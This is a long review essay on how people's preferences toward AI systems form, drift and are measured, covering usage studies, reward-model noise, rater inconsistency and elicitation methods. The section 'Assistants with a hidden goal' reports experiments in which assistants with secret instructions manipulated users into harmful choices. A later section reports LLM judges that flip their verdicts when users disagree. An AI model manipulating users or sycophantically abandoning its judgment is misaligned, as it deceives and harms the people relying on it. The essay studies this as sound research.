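How researchers interpret these messages affects how they use them. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its original response using the person's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. This makes sense if the original response was wrong, but less sense if the man in Lisbon only found out he wanted a long lunch by reading a plan without one. In that case, the museum plan was a reasonable and even useful answer, because he couldn't have asked for the lunch without it.

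### Habits that look like preferences

Two studies followed individual users over time and found a lot of habit in their requests. If using AI systems kept changing what people want, we might instead expect their requests to change as they gain experience.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. The study separated what each person asked for from the wording around it, such as "please write me a". People settled on their wording within a handful of conversations, and phrases from their early conversations were 5 to 50 times more likely to turn up again. Their tasks stayed much more varied. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, they experimented with their wording again for a while.

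This is evidence about how people ask, and their aims could be changing while their wording stays the same. Someone can open every conversation with "please write me a" for a year while moving from job applications to poems. Habit can also make a preference look firmer than it is. If a woman always asks for "a short summary" because that worked the first time, a system that counts her requests will record a strong preference for short summaries, though she may never have tried a long one. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that early wording causes later wording, since each person's writing style could explain both.

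Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a more typical group, about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Across all users, simple look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% over six months, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this shift came from new users, who used Copilot differently from the start. Individual users changed very little, so the shift is little evidence that people learned to want more from the chatbot.

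The overall share of look-ups can change even when no individual's does. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in April, and 60% of their tasks are look-ups. By September, another 100 people have joined, and 40% of their tasks are look-ups. If the original users' share is still 60%, the overall share has fallen to 50%. An average can also hide changes in individuals, as it can for people's life goals.

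Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users and automated requests, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as typical. Their categories are broad, so a person who asks for text in April and again in September counts as unchanged even if she wanted a cover letter the first time and a resignation letter the second.

### Left open, badly put or not yet formed

The right response to an incomplete request depends on why it is incomplete. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on AI systems for tasks like writing, coding and design, and distinguishes three reasons. A person may have left a detail open because any reasonable choice will do, like someone who asks for a background sound and doesn't care exactly how loud it is. She may have a definite answer in mind but have failed to convey it, like a parent who knows precisely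 what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't define it for a camera. Or her aim may be partly unformed, so that she would accept some options and reject others, but decides which only when she sees them.

If the chatbot asks our traveller whether he prefers museums or food, he might answer "food" because he already knew he preferred it, because the question led him to start forming a view, or even though he doesn't care. Only in the first case does his answer measure a preference he had before the chatbot asked.

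Ram and colleagues classified what each system's design assumes about users, and didn't try to find out what users had in mind. A large part of the papers they reviewed describe designs that assume people's aims are unformed or leave details open. Many designers therefore seem to believe that people don't arrive with complete aims, but that isn't evidence that they are right. Almost none of the systems distinguished an idea someone was trying out from one they had committed to.

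When a person's aim is unformed, many systems offer several options and build on the one the person picks. Ram and colleagues say that a different set of options would have produced a different aim. That is plausible, but it needs testing. If a designer picks the sparse layout from one set of options and the sparsest layout from a completely different set, she may have preferred sparse layouts before she saw either set.

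People may come to believe that an idea suggested by the system was their own. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, though many noticed that their choices had been swapped. An AI system's suggestions are easier to mistake for one's own, because there is no trick to notice and the person did accept them. Keeping a record of who proposed what would at least let people check.

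### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Experiments can show more directly whether an AI system changes people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment considered here, which the researchers ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, everyone said whether they would choose an AI system to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

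| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group is a good control because its members used ChatGPT for just as many days and answered the same surveys. Their preferences hardly moved, which suggests that the increase in the other groups came from what people talked about, not from getting used to the chatbot or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The increase among people who could talk about anything is perhaps more important for everyday life, because nobody told them to bring up their problems.

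However, the groups differed at the start. With about 330 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce a gap as wide as that between 31.6% and 20.2%. The difference between the groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. If the personal group had said yes more often on the first day only by chance, its figure should have fallen by the second survey, but it rose. Still, if that group contained more people who were open to AI, some of them might have moved further towards it anyway.

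These figures measure preferences, so they don't show whether anyone's aim changed. A man may have learned that ChatGPT is a better listener than he expected, which changes only his beliefs, or he may no longer care whether his brother knows how he is doing, which changes his aim.

The fall in the last two columns hints that people learned more than just that ChatGPT is a good listener. That discovery gave them no direct reason to stop choosing humans, because they could choose both an AI system and a human. Yet in the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell by about 10 points. Perhaps people came to see other people as worse listeners by comparison, or had less left to say after talking to the chatbot. They may also have treated the two questions as a choice between an AI system and a human. Far more of them would still choose a human than an AI system.

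### Which conversation moved people

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. Then they talked by text for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

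This looks like a large shift towards AI, but we can work out from the paper's statistics how many people in each group wanted a chatbot to begin with.

| Partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 46% |

People who talked to a chatbot chose AI about as often as before, while those who talked to a stranger chose it less often. The second group had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected.

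The first question was about a particular experience and the second about a future one, so people who talked to nobody might have chosen AI less often the second time. Talking to a chatbot may only have prevented that drop. A third group that talked to nobody would have shown whether this was the case. Without one, the experiments show that the two kinds of conversation had different effects, but not that talking to a chatbot made people want chatbots more.

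Participants' ratings of their partner give a good idea of why their choices moved. Before the conversation, they rated how supportive and how judgmental they expected their partner to be, and afterwards they rated how it had been. People who had wanted a human but got a chatbot came to rate its emotional support about as highly as people who wanted a chatbot had at the start, so beliefs about the partner clearly changed. Participants also rated how much each of these qualities mattered to them, but only before the conversation, so the study can't show whether their priorities changed too.

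### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants designed to steer people towards bad choices. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with a description of what the person in it needed and four possible solutions. One solution suited those needs and the other three were harmful in some way. For example, someone shopping for a fitness tracker could choose one that met the requirements, one that was over budget, one whose subscription would exceed the budget over time, or a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist.

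People rated four options, talked to one of three assistants for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the shopping problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. (The abstract instead gives 62.3% for the second assistant and 35.8% for the helpful one.) In problems about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Most people described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

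In the shopping problems, about half as much switching occurred with the helpful assistant as with the manipulative one. Without this control group, all of the switching would have looked like the result of manipulation.

Because the researchers supplied the shopper's needs, they could say which choices were mistakes, but this also limits what the experiment can reveal about people's own aims. A participant who picks the non-existent tracker has probably come to believe something false. One who picks the tracker that costs too much may have decided that the budget, one of the criteria she was given, doesn't matter. But she wasn't spending her own money. Comparing how often people switched to each kind of harmful option would help separate false beliefs from dropped criteria. Repeating the experiment with people's own money would show whether they give up real limits as easily.

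### Recording the aim first

None of these studies recorded people's own aims both before and after an AI system answered, with a comparison group that got no answer. Szymanski and colleagues recorded criteria twice, but every participant saw responses. Shi and colleagues had a control group but asked which partner people preferred, and Sabour and colleagues gave participants the aim.

A study that did all this could recruit people who have to give a wedding toast. Each would divide 100 points between making the guests laugh and moving the couple, according to how much they wanted the toast to do each. The researchers would then randomly assign them to read a funny draft by an AI system, read an equally good sentimental draft by the same system, or spend the same time thinking without a draft. Everyone would then divide the points again without seeing their earlier answer. The average points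 for laughter might follow one of these patterns.

| If people's answers change because of | Before | After thinking alone | After the funny draft | After the sentimental draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| More time to think | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Seeing any draft | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| What the draft was like | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The third pattern would suggest that reading a draft helps people discover what they want, since opposite drafts lead them to similar answers. In the fourth, people's answers move towards the draft they read. But these are averages, and people might discover different things. If half of them realised they wanted more laughter and the other half less, the average would stay at 50, so the researchers would also need to check whether each person's new answer lasted.

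Even the fourth pattern could come from a change in beliefs. Someone who reads a funny draft may learn that the AI system is good at jokes, and give laughter more points because it now seems achievable. To rule this out, the researchers could ask people, both before and after they read the draft, which toast they would give if a professional writer could write either equally well.

Asking people about their aim before they see a draft could affect their final answers. Someone who has written down "60 points for laughter" may remember the number and stick to it, which would hide any effect of the draft. They may also read the draft more critically because they have thought about what they want. Some people should therefore see a draft without answering the first question. If their final answers match those of people who answered it and saw the same draft, the first question probably did not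 affect the answers.

The researchers should ask everyone again a week later, because the students who chose between two jobs had mostly returned to their old ratings by then. They could also show each person a draft of the opposite kind. If someone who read the sentimental draft turns down a good set of jokes because she still wants to move the couple emotionally, she has an aim of her own, wherever it came from. If she is just as happy with the jokes, she was probably accepting whatever she was shown.

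## Ratings, instructions and choices as ways of telling an AI system what one wants

Raters tell an AI company which of two chatbot responses is better, and the company uses these preference labels to train a reward model, which scores new responses. Someone who wants an AI system to act for her can also write instructions or let the system learn from her past choices.

### What a reward model makes of inconsistent labels

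Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If response A wins 75% of comparisons with response B, the gap between their reward model scores is 1.10. Suppose tired raters give the wrong label 20% of the time, at random. A now wins 65% of comparisons (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks to 0.62. The reward model still scores A higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

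The wording of the instructions can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the instructions ask which response is "more thorough", and this adds 1.50 to the score of B, the longer one. The gap becomes −0.40, and A wins 40% of comparisons. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this, just as surveying more passengers wouldn't have helped the airline.

The formula also gives the same gap between A and B for very different groups of raters. A could win 75% of comparisons because every rater picks it three times in four, because three-quarters of raters always prefer it and the rest always prefer B, or because half always prefer it and the other half choose at random. With only one label from each rater, a company can't tell these groups apart. A chatbot that adapts to each user would help the second group, but in the third it would be adapting partly to random choices.

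Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks option A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which may be worth training on. They object to also treating random answers, and answers that depend only on how the question is worded, as weak preferences.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in the PRISM ratings and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. They used text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that a computer can compare, to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. On scales of about 100 points, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

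Many of these pairs aren't contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. Nearly all the others had identical prompts but different responses, so people may have given different ratings because the answers differed. The result also depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. A much wider pool of PRISM pairs in the appendix gives 55% instead of 19.9%.

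The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was more harmful. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Someone who rated the second request 20 points higher did what the researchers expected, but still counted towards the 35.7%. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were of this kind.

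The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence.

| What both requests asked about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

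For the app, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two wordings, but the differences almost cancelled out. For the reactor, the average rating fell by 15 points, but the two wordings may not mean the same thing. One mentions ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage, while the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like reckless engineering.

PluriHarms never showed anyone the same wording twice. One person rated two differently worded reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but that person might have given the same words a very different rating an hour later.

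Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone had rated the same response, from the same chatbot to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in using the rating task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

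The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't infer from these shares how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they learned little from finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude.

### Whether to drop the inconsistent raters

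Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent raters from PluriHarms raised the average harm rating and changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. If inconsistent raters added only random error, dropping them should have made little difference to the average.

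But their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as animal cruelty, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. It doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose two raters' scores are equally spread out overall. One rates four requests about animal cruelty at 20, 45, 70 and 95, because they range from mild to horrifying, and the other rates all four at 95. The measure counts the first rater as less consistent, though she may have read more carefully.

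This could also explain part of the 13-point difference. People who think every request on a theme is very harmful will rate them all near 100, so they will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary.

The 18.6% is also hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't show how it follows from the simulation's counts. In the simulation, which used panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. To know whether consistency matters, we would also need to know how many verdicts change when the panels come from a random half of the raters.

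Defenders of current practice could reply that statisticians already have models that allow for careless raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different problems need different remedies, since a company should discard an answer given at random but rewrite a question whose wording sways people. They are right about the remedies, though a richer noise model could help a company choose between them. The model would need data from the same people answering the same items more than once, in more than one wording.

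Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation that raters were generally careless. But someone can read a question about self-harm carefully and still move the slider almost anywhere for a greeting, because he has no reason to care how it scores. Whether he is careless or indifferent, his rating of the greeting contains no information about what he wants.

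### Swapping a rater's choice

Raters also accept choices they didn't make, like the people who defended the wrong photograph. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each picked the better response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked why they had picked it. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps.

One person chose a response that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

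The 91% is probably an overestimate of how often people failed to notice. In a questionnaire afterwards, 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had never objected. Wu also counted an objection only if someone said outright that the response was not the one they had selected. A person who just wrote that the response was poor counted as not noticing.

The display also made the swaps hard to spot. It showed a single response without its label or the alternative, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. The 50 online workers, who each judged 20 short pairs, may not be typical of trained raters who do this work for months.

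Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether people noticed the swap, because a company records only the label and never learns about doubts that raters keep to themselves. But the swap happened after people had chosen, and in ordinary rating the company records the original choice, so the experiment doesn't show that preference labels are wrong. It does show that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check those choices. When people didn't notice a swap, their explanations for the choice they hadn't made were about as long as their explanations for real choices and took about as long to write.

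To find out whether the labels themselves are reliable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again. The closest evidence is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs 56.1% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. We would expect about that much agreement if raters split 67 to 33 on every pair. But this compares different people, so it can't distinguish raters who change their answers from raters who consistently disagree with each other.

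### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset after randomly flipping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores for better and worse responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% were wrong for a larger one. But with 10% of labels wrong, the small model's accuracy at picking the better response fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

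Wu considers this dangerous because companies usually check accuracy and would miss the damage. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors should shrink the gap in scores without changing the order. In the example where A wins 75% of comparisons, the gap halves when about 23% of labels are wrong, and A still comes first. So if the errors really are random, it is mostly good news that accuracy holds up.

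The smaller gap can still matter when a company uses the reward model to select responses. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses and judged the winners with a model trained on the unflipped labels. Selection helped less as more labels were flipped, and with half of them flipped it did no better than picking at random. The winners' scores from all the reward models still rose with the number of candidates, which Wu describes as an illusion of improvement. A rising score isn't evidence of quality, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four.

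It also mattered which labels were wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs whose responses scored closest together removed nearly all of the signal, while flipping them on the 30% whose scores were furthest apart left most of it. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close pairs. The formula would lead us to expect the opposite, since changing a 52–48 split to 48–52 should hardly matter, so someone should replicate the result before companies rely on it.

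### Language models as raters

Companies increasingly use language models to compare responses, which is cheaper than paying people. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by letting each one choose a response and then calmly telling it that it had chosen the other. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

The models had an advantage over the human raters because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning from those answers and left only the choice, four of the fifteen models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still almost never accepted it. The experiment therefore tests how well a model uses the text in front of it rather than whether it has a stable preference.

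Most of the models changed their choice when someone disagreed with it. When the next message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model switched in 91% of cases. These models are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

Like people, language models often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A company that replaces its human raters with a model therefore still has to decide whether to ask for choices or scores, and the two may produce different rankings. Even perfectly consistent answers would only show how the model ranks the options, and people may rank them differently.

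### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

A person who delegates a decision to an AI system can describe what she wants or show it what she has chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in a study of 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then, while able to look back at those choices, wrote instructions for an AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose for them. Later, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their answers affected how much money they received.

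| What the AI system knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI system wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Predictions from the past choices were more accurate than those from the written instructions, but only by three percentage points, or less than half a question per person. Most of the correct predictions required no information about the person, probably because people tend to choose alike. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

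The instructions that the AI system wrote did almost as well as choices, so instructions can evidently carry nearly as much information. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, and the AI-written ones 1,546. People may have struggled to describe their preferences, as Ellis and Huang conclude, or just not wanted to write that much. When Ellis and Huang repeated this with GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote did no better than people's own.

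Choices had the biggest advantage for people who had made inconsistent choices of the kind that Allais described. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and therefore harder to put into words. Among people who had made no such choices, the two methods did about equally well.

But this comparison treats people's later choices as the truth about what they want. Suppose a woman instructs the AI system to take the bet with the higher average payoff, then takes a safer bet herself. A system that followed her instructions is marked wrong on that question. But if she would call her own choice a mistake once she saw the conflict, as many people did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the system chose better for her than she did. Ellis and Huang could test this by showing people the questions where their instructions and choices disagree and asking which they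 stand by.

### Whether people know which method suits them

Ellis and Huang also had people decide whether the AI system should use their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that later predicted their choices better, not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often don't recognise which method works better for them.

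That may be too harsh, because it was nearly impossible to foresee which method would do better for a given person. The two methods made different predictions on about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three per person. The system with the past choices finished three percentage points ahead overall, so it must have been right on about 56% of those questions. The result for any one person therefore depended on about three questions, on each of which the two methods had nearly even odds of being right.

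Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, so always choosing past choices would have been right 62% of the time, excluding ties. With about 200 people, the participants' 56% has a margin of error of about seven points, so they may have done about as well as that simple rule. The results also don't show that instructions really serve some people better, because even if past choices were slightly better for everyone, instructions would come out ahead for many people by chance.

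People greatly overestimated how far apart the two methods would be. When Ellis and Huang gave AI models both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Users would probably want to decide for themselves which the model should follow.

Lotteries are also a favourable test of how well past choices show what people want, because people's aims were presumably much the same in both rounds. Our traveller's earlier bookings might show that he avoids long layovers, but they wouldn't show that he has to arrive by Saturday this time, which he can tell the system in one sentence.

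### Explaining one's own preferences

People may also be wrong about why they choose as they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people descriptions of 16 imaginary work emails. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Together, the participants made 750 choices between two emails, each time picking the one they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to.

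Participants in Lai and colleagues' study tended to want help with replies that took a lot of effort (a correlation of 0.60), while urgency had no overall relationship with their choices. When they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but the near tie shows that people did recognise that effort mattered.

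They may also have been partly right about urgency. On average, people seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine, and much less when it was new. If urgency makes people more willing to hand over routine replies and less willing to hand over unusual ones, the two effects can cancel out in the overall correlation even though urgency affects many choices. This pattern was not statistically significant, but it would be hard to detect with only 16 emails.

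Lai and colleagues also point out that urgency came up in 20% of the explanations people gave at the time, while 66% of people mentioned it when looking back. But people mentioned an average of 2.8 themes when looking back and about one at the time, so urgency's share of all themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to 24%.

To see how much the mismatch would matter, Lai and colleagues predicted people's choices with simple rules. A rule based on the stated ranking was right 57.7% of the time, one that weighted the four factors equally 58.9%, and one based on people's actual choices 61.3%. The stated-ranking rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, a much bigger difference than their near-tie justified. The best rule had an unfair advantage because it took its weights from the same choices it was predicting, but a model tested on choices it hadn't seen still beat the stated ranking,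 with 60.5%.

In both of these studies, people's earlier choices predict their later ones slightly better than their own descriptions do. This helps a designer decide when to offer a draft, but it only weakly supports ignoring what people say, especially when they are stating an aim rather than explaining a habit.

### Helping people work out an answer

If people partly construct their preferences while answering, an elicitation procedure can try to help them do it well. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that survey designers act as architects, helping people build their preferences. Instead of asking for a single price for a wetland, the designers would have people list what matters about it, judge each of these separately, and decide how much of one they would trade for another. The designers would then combine these judgments and check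 how much the total changes when the judgments do.

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compared standards for measuring preferences to a building code. A building inspector has no original house to compare the new one with, but can check whether the builders avoided known faults. Similarly, a researcher who can't compare an answer with a true preference can check whether the person saw enough options, thought about what they were trying to achieve, and faced the trade-offs. A good process doesn't guarantee that people will give the same answer every time, but it gives them better reasons for their answer.

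Most current work on clarifying questions assumes instead that the person already has an answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as how much better the assistant can expect to do once it hears the reply:

$$V(\text{question}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid \text{reply}]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

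Suppose an assistant is choosing between a short flight and a cheap one with a long layover, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller minds long layovers. If he does, the short flight is worth 90 to him and the cheap one 20. If he doesn't, they are worth 70 and 80. Without asking, the assistant should book the short flight, which is worth 82 on average. If it asks first, it can book the right flight either way, for an average of 86. Asking raises the average by 4 points, so the assistant should ask only if the bother of answering is worth less than 4 points to him.

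Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose which questions to ask by removing some details from image descriptions and rewarding the assistant for each one it recovered. A language model simulated a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. In a test with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

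Those people had a picture to match, so they knew what they wanted before the first question. The method suits someone who knows what she wants but has left part of it out. If someone hasn't yet decided whether the family in her picture should look happy or tired, asking may lead her to decide, and her decision may depend on how the assistant asks. The formula doesn't allow for that, because it treats U as fixed before the question. Showing her two quick sketches would probably help her more than asking.

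### A short protocol

The evidence so far suggests five additions to an ordinary rating task or set of instructions. The cheapest is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items again, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

The recommended 15 to 20 repeats per rater are too few to judge individuals. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Repeats are more useful for finding out which kinds of question get steady answers.

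Some of the repeats should use different but equivalent wording, and some should show the two responses in the opposite order. A company can then compare how often people agree with themselves when the wording stays the same and when it changes. For choices between two responses, it might find one of these patterns.

| Same answer, same wording | Same answer, new wording | Likely explanation | What to do |
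|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | Settled preferences | Use the labels |
| 75% | 74% | Random error or close calls | Collect more labels |
| 95% | 70% | The wording affects the answer | Fix the question, or average over several wordings |
| 51% | 50% | No preference | Leave the labels out |

Even with the first pattern, raters may mean different things by "better". To check, the company can show them contrasting options that differ mainly in one respect, such as an accurate but blunt reply and a gentler one that leaves something out. Someone giving an AI system instructions can also use contrasts to discover what she forgot to mention. The company should show different people different contrasts, chosen at random, so that it can tell whether their criteria depend on the examples they saw.

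Raters should also be able to answer "no preference". In the earlier example, where half the raters prefer A and the other half toss a coin, the company could then see that half of them don't mind. Lazy raters might overuse this option, so the company could ask those who choose it whether the responses are equally good or they can't judge. Dohmen and Gerasimou dealt with this problem by making it slightly costly to decline to choose.

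Finally, people should have a chance to revise their answers. Raters could see their conflicting answers side by side, with no hint that either is wrong, and change one, both or neither. This would also help raters whose criteria drifted as they worked. The company should keep the original answers, because people may revise under pressure rather than on reflection.

An AI agent could draft instructions from a user's past choices and let her correct them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, AI-written instructions predicted choices almost as well as the choices themselves did, and a paragraph is easier to check than a list of bets. But the user might approve whatever the system writes. Researchers could test for this by giving some people a draft based on a stranger's choices, as suggested for PRISM-X.

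## Models that hold the objective fixed and models that let it move

Anyone who builds an AI system to act for someone has to decide whether that person's objective can change. Most models from economics and computer science hold the objective fixed, and their designers attribute changes in behaviour to prices, information or mistakes. In a few recent models, the objective grows during a conversation or changes because of what the system does.

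### Changed behaviour without changed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, and look to prices, incomes or knowledge to explain changes in behaviour. This was a working rule rather than a finding about the mind, adopted because a change of taste could explain any change in behaviour. For example, an economist who says that men stopped buying hats because they stopped liking them could say the same about any fall in sales. If the economist says instead that low car roofs made hats a nuisance, others can check whether hat sales fell fastest where more people bought cars.

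Many people like music more the more they hear, but Stigler and Becker argued that their objective doesn't change. In this account, a listener wants to enjoy music all along, and hearing more of it makes her better at producing that enjoyment. Say a concert ticket costs $30 and a novice gets one unit of enjoyment from it. Twenty years later, the ticket costs $60, but she has a trained ear and gets four units. Each unit now costs her $15 instead of $30, so she goes more often, although she cares about enjoyment exactly as much as before.

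This explanation is testable only if someone measures skill separately from attendance. For example, frequent concertgoers should be better at recognising a theme when it returns. People who expect to listen for forty more years should also be more willing to sit through baffling early concerts than people who expect to listen for five. Without such tests, any rise in attendance can be attributed to skill as easily as to taste. The defence of basic ends had the same problem, because its defender could always say that a patient's new aim served some older, vaguer one.

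The assumption that tastes are fixed also suits an economist better than an assistant. If it is wrong, the economist makes a bad prediction and may learn of the mistake from the data, but the assistant keeps working towards something the person no longer wants.

### A machine that learns one fixed reward

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a fixed objective into *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, which scores every outcome. The robot therefore does better by learning what she wants. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the best strategy may include the person actively teaching the robot, and that results are worse when each side acts as if alone.

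In a hypothetical example, a woman gets 5.1 points of pleasure from each rose in her garden and 4.9 from each tulip. She plants two flowers while a robot watches, and it then fills the bed with either 90 flowers of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would plant two roses, worth 10.2 points. The robot would then conclude that she cares mainly about roses and plant 90 of them, worth 459. If she plants one of each instead, she gets only 10.0 points, but the robot plants 50 of each, worth 500. Giving up 0.2 points on her own flowers teaches the robot that she values both kinds, which makes its planting worth 41 points more to her.

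The lesson works because she knows what the flowers are worth to her, and because their worth doesn't change once the robot starts planting. Only the robot is uncertain about her reward. But many of the people in the last two sections didn't know what they wanted from an AI system until they had seen its answer.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people know their own reward. An observer tries to infer a person's reward only from what she does while she is still learning what she likes. If she watches three horror films in a week, a system that assumes she knows her taste will infer that she loves horror, while one that accounts for learning will allow for the possibility that she may be trying it out. But both systems assume that her reward is fixed. If the three films gave her a taste for horror, either system could infer from her later choices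 that she had liked it all along.

### Whether a true preference lies beneath the errors

Economists who advise governments want to judge policies by what people prefer, but this is difficult when people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that an economist should rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented.

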